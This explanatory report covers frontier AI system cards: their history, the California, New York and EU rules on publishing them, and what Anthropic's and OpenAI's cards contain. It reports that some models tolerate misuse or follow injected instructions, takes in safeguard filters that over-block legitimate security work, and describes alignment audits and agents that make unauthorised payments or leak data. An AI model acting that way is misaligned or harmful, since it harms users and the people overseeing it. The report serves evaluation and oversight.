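# Frontier AI system cards: what they contain, why they grew long, and whether they suit frequent releases

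## What a system card is and where it came from

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes about a new model, explaining how it tested the model, what risks it found, what protections it added and why it released the model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish one with their major releases. The name dates from 2022, but the form descends from the model card, a document of one or two pages that a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed in 2018.

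OpenAI's release of two models on November 17, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, illustrates what a system card is. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promotes Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, and most of its sections deal with coding, office work, computer use and price. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day, as a set of web pages and as a PDF. It covers training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, their abilities in three dangerous areas, and the protections around them. The three areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. By the next morning, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) had reported that OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top of its scale, and "High" for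 biology and chemistry, while only Astra reached "High" for self-improvement.

Two weeks later, SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It had access to Astra from October 26, three weeks before launch, and tested several variants of the model with different protections. An early variant, which ran without the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, rarely refused the requests in one of the tests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The model with the full set of protections had refused them from the start.

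### Terms

Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers of frontier models usually publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find one. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections.

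Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the second if it could substitute for the few specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated this model as passing the first threshold but not the second, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

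A model that passes a threshold needs safeguards. These protections can be built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, or placed around it, such as filtering requests and answers or limiting who gets access.

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and testers may see a different one from the one customers get. Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets no credit even if it knows the answer, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, though even that version sometimes refused. Anthropic also gave the people probing it web search and research tools.

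In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. Developers also use the term when experts try to find out how much a model could help an attacker. Anthropic's experts in chemistry and biology scored that help from 0 to 4, and they did not always agree. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. A model can cause harm there too, so both developers now discuss internal deployment in their cards.

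### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) addressed small, single-purpose models used in policing, medicine, schools and hiring, whose buyers had no good way to tell where they would fail. The usual example was face detection. Commercial systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made far more errors on historically marginalised groups. People found these faults only after the products were in use. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, had long supplied datasheets showing how a part behaves under different conditions.

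So Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short record to accompany every released model, under nine headings:

1. Model details: who built it, when, which version and type it is, the licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they rule out.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary.
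4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the decision thresholds, and why the developers chose them.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the results, and the reasons for picking them.
6. Training data: the same detail where possible, and otherwise at least how the data divide across the relevant factors.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each factor separately and for factors in combination.
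8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Most of the paper's argument concerns the seventh heading. A single accuracy figure for a whole population can hide the fact that a model works well for men and lighter-skinned women but badly for darker-skinned women, so the card has to report results for each group and for combinations of groups. Cards were meant to help buyers compare models and make them less likely to use one where it was unsuitable. The paper's two sample cards describe a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

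Mitchell and colleagues also made concessions to companies by not asking them to reveal proprietary training techniques and by accepting that they might be unable to describe their training data in full. Frontier developers still use that latitude. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, for example, has a few paragraphs on training data, which it summarizes as a "proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

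Model cards caught on. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, encourages uploaders to write one, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them. It also tested whether having a card affects a model's popularity, and found a moderate effect on downloads. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, summarises evidence that their quality varies a great deal and that the sections on evaluation and limitations, which a cautious buyer would want most, are often incomplete or absent. The cards are voluntary and nobody checks them, so people tend to fill in whatever is easiest to write.

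### From the model to the system

A model card also leaves out everything around the model. People use a product, which includes an interface, filters, access rules and often other models, and the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. In SecureBio's test of Astra, the early variant rarely refused by itself but always refused with its filters. Readers would have drawn opposite conclusions from a document about the model and one about the system.

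The term "system card" appeared early in 2022, with more than one meaning. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. Meta argued that risk arises along the whole path from data through model to product. Its cards, which numbered 22 by 2025, mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them and which settings they can change.

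Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, used the term in a much stricter sense, for the scorecard from a formal audit of the algorithms that help decide who gets bail or credit. The scorecard has 56 criteria in a grid of four rows (data, model, code, system) and four columns (development, assessment, mitigation, assurance). The criteria cover the code and the surrounding organisation as well as the model's accuracy, and they include what people did about the problems they found.

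"System card" is now generally used in OpenAI's sense. In April 2022 the company published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, describing the risks it foresaw and the filters and access limits it had added. Its March 2023 card for GPT-4 went further. More than fifty outside experts had red-teamed the model, and OpenAI compared an early version's answers with those of the version it launched. This kind of card has the wide scope of the 2022 proposals but no auditor, and the developer runs most of the tests and writes the document. Anthropic says in its Fable 5.1 card that it ran the majority of evaluations in-house and that outside testers added to them.

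The last development that shaped the system card was the safety framework. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Once a company has said publicly that certain abilities will trigger certain protections, it needs to report whether a new model has those abilities, and the card was the obvious place to do so. Anthropic reported such tests for Claude 3 in March 2024, in a document it still called a model card. OpenAI did the same in its GPT-4o system card that August. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help a buyer decide whether a model suited a particular use. A developer that sets thresholds also has to use the card to justify releasing the model at all, and none of the nine headings covers that.

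Developers never settled on one name for these documents. In 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that Google still published "model cards" for its Gemini models and Microsoft published "Transparency Notes" that served much the same purpose as system cards. They reasonably complained that the lack of a common structure makes products hard to compare.

### Who reads them

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card, from software developers to the people a model affects, who might use the card to seek a remedy. In practice, a frontier system card has a narrower range of readers, and they want different things from it.

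Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat write that a business adopting an AI system needs to know which uses are out of scope, how reliable the system is, and which known weaknesses call for extra checks or a human reviewer. Current cards contain such facts, though they can be hard to find. For example, Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a result relevant to companies planning to let the model act on their computers. Without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

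To judge a score, researchers need to know which checkpoint the developer tested, what elicitation it used, and which version of the test it ran. For example, Anthropic recently updated a test of virology knowledge. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and the older model Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic regards these differences as meaningless, and it is probably right, but a researcher who mixed figures from two cards without knowing about the update could still have seen a trend in them.

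Regulators have to compare what a company did with what it promised and what the law now requires, so they need explicit statements about thresholds, tests and safeguards. Journalists need the main findings in plain words within hours. The EconoTimes article takes a minute to read and consists almost entirely of ratings. The chapter with those ratings starts on page 71 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), though the card opens with a safety overview and OpenAI also published a short overview separately.

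The developer's own staff also read system cards. Those who decide on a release need the evidence in one place, and those who test the next model need to know what the last team did and which tests it no longer trusted. In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic says it plans to retire one biology test because it doubts that the scores mean much outside the test.

### Neighbouring documents

A system card is easy to confuse with other documents published around a model's release. Some are technical reports written for engineers, such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model. Others are risk reports, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026).

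| Document | What it covers | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | A new model and its safeguards: tests, risks, reasons for release | With the release | OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 |
| Technical report | How the developer built a model and how well it performs | Around the release, if at all | DeepSeek's for V3 |
| Launch post | What the model offers customers, its price and availability | On release day | OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 |
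| Safety framework | Which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, and what it does when one appears | Before the releases it governs, with occasional revisions | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Risk report | The risk from all of a developer's models together | Periodically | Anthropic's of August 2026 |

System cards overlap with technical reports and launch posts. The GPT-4 system card was attached to a technical report, and launch posts often include findings from cards. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 discussed alignment briefly and referred readers to the card for the full assessment. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described some of its safety work in a post and promised more detail in the card at launch.

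Cards and risk reports depend on each other most closely. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic raised the rating in its August risk report to reflect incidents during cybersecurity tests. The full argument is in a chapter of more than sixty pages in the risk report, and the card has about three pages on how the new model affects that argument and the overall rating.

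## What must be published, and when

Publishing a system card was voluntary in the United States until January 1, 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The act requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model. The European Union has had binding rules since August 2025, but the main report goes to a regulator, and the public may get only a summary or nothing. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. In their safety frameworks, developers have also made promises, some of which go further than the law.

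### California's transparency report

SB 53 covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That count includes any later fine-tuning, so a small update to a covered model is also covered. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training such a model, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties and are the only ones who face civil penalties.

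The publication duty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model, or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, the developer must post a transparency report on its website. Every frontier developer has to give its web address, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of four more things:

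- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- whatever else it did to follow its own safety framework

A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty, so no second document is needed. The law requires no minimum set of tests and no section on alignment or regressions, and summaries are enough. A developer could probably comply in a few pages, so the law does not explain why current cards are so long.

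"Catastrophic risk" is also narrow. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, privacy or harm to a user's mental health, so developers that include these in a card do so voluntarily.

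Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. Access for testing does not count, so SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra in October did not trigger a reporting requirement. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a release to a few approved organisations seems to need a report, just as a general release does. Use inside the company, however heavy, is not deployment.

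SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they give the office in writing. The office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will report each year, in anonymized form, on serious safety incidents, but not on the internal-use summaries. The public may therefore learn little through SB 53 about a model that a company uses heavily but never releases.

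Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether in a system card or a press release, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

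Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and trivial for the biggest developers. Being sued over a safety report would probably hurt them more than the fine.

### Who decides what is "substantially modified"

SB 53 does not define how big a modification must be to require a new report. Instead, each large developer sets its own threshold, which it must then follow, and explains in its published framework how it determines whether a modification meets it.

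A developer's framework still binds it, because breaking the framework is a violation with the same penalty as failing to publish. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to post the new version and a justification. It therefore can't quietly loosen a definition when a release makes it inconvenient, though it can choose a lenient one from the start. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so their duty depends on a term that nobody has defined for them.

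A harder problem is that small upgrades add up. If a company ships five in a row, none of them substantial compared with the one before, the fifth may be far stronger than the last model with a report. Under a careful framework, the company would compare each upgrade with the last documented model, but SB 53 does not require that.

California has no obvious plan to fill the gap. Each year from 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

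### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It required a yearly independent audit and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed both provisions and added California's transparency report, with the same trigger and nearly the same wording, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' reports identical. Large developers will also have to send New York the quarterly summaries on internal use.

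Two differences matter for cards. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could define what counts as a substantial modification, and developers would probably not keep a looser definition just for California.

Illinois followed with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It too requires public transparency reports for new frontier models, and it also requires the outside audit that New York dropped. The audit and framework duties start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

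Congress could replace all of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Little would change for anyone writing a card, because the federal transparency report would have much the same contents and the same deadline, at or before release, according to the comparison in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The bigger additions are that licensed outside auditors would check large developers every six months and the Secretary of Commerce could set criteria for when a modification is "substantial".

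The draft has since become a bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose supporters describe it in statements on Capitol Releases as a uniform standard to replace a "fifty-state patchwork". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted stronger legislation, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that it would also override state laws. SB 53's own terms provide that it yields to any federal law that preempts it. State AI laws may also be challenged in court, and the Department of Justice's January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), set up a team to do this. The state duties remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

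### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers usually meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused, so Meta must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

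A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith, it can have up to 15 more business days, provided it hands over an interim version at once. The full report has to contain:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, how it differs from earlier models, its expected uses and the versions on offer
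- the reasons for going ahead: why the remaining risks are acceptable and by what margin, what would make that justification fail, and how the company reached the decision
- the risk assessment itself, with test results, uncertainties, safeguards and security measures, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
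- any developments that have changed the wider picture of risk

The second item goes further than anything in SB 53. California requires a developer to report what it found, while the EU also requires the developer's argument for release, including the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold.

The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds. More training, new tools, extra computing power at the time of use, a serious incident or a better test could each provide such grounds. If the developer's own change to the model is the cause, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the new version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says developers must go through the risk process before a significant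 update as well as before a new release.

A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due for release in less than a month.

Under the code, developers have fewer obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The comparison model must normally have had the full assessment itself, which limits how far risk can drift over successive comparisons. The new model must not open up new ways to cause serious harm, must score no higher on quick tests for each risk (small gains that add no real risk are allowed), and must have no other known difference that would raise the risk. If it meets these conditions, the developer can skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly update, but must still provide a Model Report if the model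 is new.

Almost all of this stays private. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The duty to publish is weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must publish high-level summaries when that is needed to reduce risks, and "similarly safe or safer" models are exempt. European readers therefore depend a good deal on California's SB 53, which requires a company that sells in both places to publish a transparency report anyway. Unlike the AI Office, Californian officials aren't entitled under SB 53 to a fuller report on a released model than the public gets.

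### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments apart. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic offers the compliance document as that framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore probably not violate SB 53, unless Anthropic had also misled people about it.

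The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It promises the same for an internal model within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed in public. Because both comparisons are with models already analysed in public, a series of small upgrades would eventually require a new analysis.

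In the policy, Anthropic assumes that a system card comes out with each release, but its explicit promises concern the other documents. Those promises can change quickly. The policy had five versions in 2026, according to Anthropic's version history and the current policy, and the May version changed the rules for these single-model analyses.

The other four developers made looser promises in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's April framework is the most specific, though it sets no deadline for publication. For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area and its reasons for releasing the model, plus information on safeguards if the model had reached its "High" level. Google DeepMind's September framework is mainly about telling governments when a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses a serious risk that the company has not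 dealt with. Meta wrote in February that it would keep sharing information through model cards and research papers. xAI's August framework lists things the company "may" publish, including benchmark results for major releases.

SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework and review it every year, so some of these texts may have been replaced. They still show how little a developer had to promise before 2026. During that period, cards sometimes came out late or not at all.

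| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before release | Everyone | Public, with redactions |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | A large developer's assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Private |
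| SB 53 framework change | A material change to the framework | 30 days | Everyone | Public, with redactions |
| SB 53 incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Mostly private |
| RAISE Act transparency report (from January 1, 2027) | As in SB 53 | At or before release | Everyone | Public |
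| EU Model Report | Putting a model with systemic risk on the EU market | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Private |
| EU Model Report update | Loss of the justification for release; for the most capable models, also the calendar | Before release of a deliberate change; otherwise within a reasonable time, and at least every six months for the most capable models | AI Office, within five business days of the update | Private |
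| EU public summary | A need to publish in order to assess or reduce systemic risk | None fixed | Everyone | Public, high-level |
| Anthropic's risk report (voluntary) | The calendar | Every three to six months | Everyone | Public, with redactions |
| Anthropic's single-model analysis (voluntary) | A significantly more capable public model, or significantly greater risk from an internal one | When the public model is deployed; 30 days for an internal one | Everyone | Public |
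| OpenAI's test results and reasons for release (voluntary, 2025 version) | A major deployment | None fixed | Everyone | Public, with redactions |

### A modest upgrade, six weeks later

Suppose a large developer sells in California and the EU and has signed the EU code. On October 1, 2026, it releases a flagship model with a full system card. On November 12, it releases an upgrade, which is the same underlying model trained a little further. The upgrade writes somewhat better code and has the same safeguards.

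In California, what the company must publish depends on whether the upgrade "substantially" modifies the flagship. The upgrade is certainly a frontier model, because the flagship's training counts towards the 10^26 operations. If the changes pass the threshold in the company's own framework, it must publish a transparency report by November 12. If they don't, it doesn't have to publish anything, unless someone can argue that the upgrade is a "new" model, another term that SB 53 leaves undefined. A new name and a launch post announcing a leap in ability would help that argument. The summary on internal use is due on its usual schedule either way.

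In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so the company would have to decide whether to update October's Model Report. Because better coding could make the model better at hacking, the company would have to check whether its October justification still holds and, if the change materially undermines it, finish a full assessment before November 12. If the upgrade scores about the same as the flagship on tests for each risk, it may qualify as similarly safe, and the October report can stand for now. If the company had trained the upgrade from scratch, it would need a new Model Report even if the model were no more capable than the old one.

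A company with Anthropic's policy would have no extra voluntary duty, because a modest upgrade is not "significantly more capable" and the next risk report would cover it within months. New York's law would not yet apply. From January, the same release would also raise the question of what "substantially" means under that law, and the state's regulator can define the term itself.

If a company is unsure whether an upgrade counts as a substantial change, the easiest course in California is to publish a short report anyway. SB 53 requires only basic facts and summaries, and most of the facts will not have changed since October. Testing the upgrade well enough to summarise it accurately takes time, but a responsible developer would need to do much of that testing anyway to find out whether the change was substantial.

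## What a card contains, section by section

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on September 22, 2026, covers far more than SB 53 requires. Opus 5.5 is an upgrade to Claude Opus 5, which came out two months earlier, and Anthropic reports that the new model matches or beats Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many tests.

Anthropic keeps its cards in a fixed order. In the Fable 5.1 card, from three weeks earlier, Anthropic divided the space like this:

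| Chapter | Pages in the Fable 5.1 card | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | What is the model, and which version did Anthropic test? |
| Safety-framework evaluations | 31 | Does the model pass a threshold for catastrophic risk? |
| Cyber | 14 | How much could it help an attacker, and do the safeguards prevent that? |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | How does it answer harmful or sensitive requests? |
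| Agentic safety | 13 | What can go wrong when it acts on a computer? |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Does it do things that nobody wanted? |
| Model welfare | 27 | Could it have interests of its own, and how does it seem to be faring? |
| Capabilities | 40 | How good is it at useful work? |

The alignment chapter is longer than the chapters on cyber, harmlessness and agentic safety combined. The first five chapters of Anthropic's November card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still cover the same subjects in the same order.

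### Training and release process

The opening chapter gives background on the model and contains no test results. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says that its web crawler follows websites' instructions and doesn't access password-protected pages, and that outside platforms supply the crowd workers who compare answers and probe for faults. Anthropic also says that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026 and, as SB 53 requires, states that Claude is multilingual and produces only text.

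The passage most worth reading explains which version of the model Anthropic tested. Results come from the final snapshot unless Anthropic notes otherwise. For each test, Anthropic used either Mythos 5.1, to measure what the model can do, or Fable 5.1, to measure what an ordinary customer would get.

Outside testers may see other versions again, and Anthropic says their findings feed into both its risk ratings and its decision to launch.

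### Safety-framework evaluations

This chapter covers the catastrophic risks addressed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the Fable 5.1 card, about half of the chapter is on chemical and biological weapons. The rest covers whether the model could automate AI research and includes a short update on misalignment.

The weapons tests include expert ratings of how much the model helps and automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences to meet a target. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 crosses Anthropic's first threshold, for help with known weapons, but not its second, for help with new ones. It argued this mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold. Readers have to open the Fable 5.1 card to find out what those weaknesses were.

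Anthropic often bases its argument about a new model on its assessment of an earlier one. When it released Opus 5 in July, it relied on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This saves work and is often sound, but the conclusion depends on the quality of the earlier assessment.

To assess AI research capability, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Its internal measures showed no such doubling, and it judged Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its research staff. Readers can't check this because the evidence concerns work inside the company.

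The outside evidence comes from METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave it five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to check Anthropic's thresholds or the model's alignment. METR drafted its summary for the card, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final version.

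In the card, Anthropic says only that the external findings are consistent with its own view. Ten days of testing can turn up evidence against a company's judgement, but it can also miss such evidence, so finding none is weak confirmation.

For misalignment, Anthropic kept the "low" rating from its August risk report.

### Cyber

The cyber chapter covers the model's capabilities and then the safeguards. In the Fable 5.1 card, six pages report how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, using four tests. The next seven describe which requests the safeguard filters are supposed to catch and how well they hold up when people attack them.

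Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, though the card's summary doesn't give the scores. It saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, while anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5. Readers therefore need to know whether the safeguards on Opus 5.5 work.

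Anthropic says the filters enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5 and are about as hard to defeat as those on Fable 5.1. It found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its protections with the most serious consequences. For now, Anthropic has set the filters more cautiously than usual while it works on reducing false alarms, so they will sometimes block customers' legitimate security work.

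### Safeguards and harmlessness

Most of this chapter is about everyday misuse and vulnerable users. Testers send the model single harmful requests, then hold longer conversations in which the harm emerges gradually. They also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see whether it refuses too often. Other tests cover child safety, suicide, eating disorders, political bias and elections.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 overall. It gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its score on election integrity fell slightly, within the margin of error.

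A list of small regressions like this is useful to a company that runs, say, a service for people with addictions. It is less useful for judging overall safety, because customers usually get the model with extra instructions added. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its website, claude.ai, the safety instructions there improved how the model handled harmful requests, both single ones and those in longer conversations.

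OpenAI's tests in this area are deliberately harder. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, because models already scored close to the maximum on its earlier tests. It warns that the error rates are therefore much higher than in normal use. Comparing them with Anthropic's figures would tell a reader almost nothing about the models, because the questions differ in difficulty.

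### Agentic safety

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or clicking through websites. It can do harm because its user wants it to, or because it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. The second kind of attack is called prompt injection.

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, which is consistent with its low rate of refusing malicious ones. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

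The chapter also includes a simulated influence campaign, in which testers score how well a model can plan and run a covert operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The equivalent version of Mythos 5.1 had earlier scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

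Prompt injection results depend heavily on how a developer counts successful attacks. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, ran a separate test with 1,810 of them. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against Sol.

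The attacks were different, but repetition also matters. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 15 times has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 0.14

Real attackers can often try again, so the figure for repeated attempts is usually the better guide.

### Alignment assessment

In this section, the developer looks for harmful or dishonest behaviour that comes from the model itself. Anthropic's main tool is an automated audit that puts the model through many simulated situations, which other AI models help run and grade. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

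Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the result the best of any model so far. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to undo. It had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to its tests, because a model may behave well in short, tidy tests but badly when it gets stuck.

The rest of the chapter is partly a check on the audit. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also monitored how its own staff used the model, reviewed training data, tested honesty and examined the model's internal workings. It included about a page on the audit's likely blind spots and a review of the whole assessment by Claude, which might catch errors but is far from independent.

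In its alignment chapter, OpenAI describes a test in which models did office work in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI counted how often something went wrong, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions on when to ask the user first | 18.8% | 3.4% |
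| With those instructions, as users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra is better in both rows. OpenAI was right to print both, because the first suggests an improvement of more than five times, while the second, which is closer to what users experience, suggests less than three.

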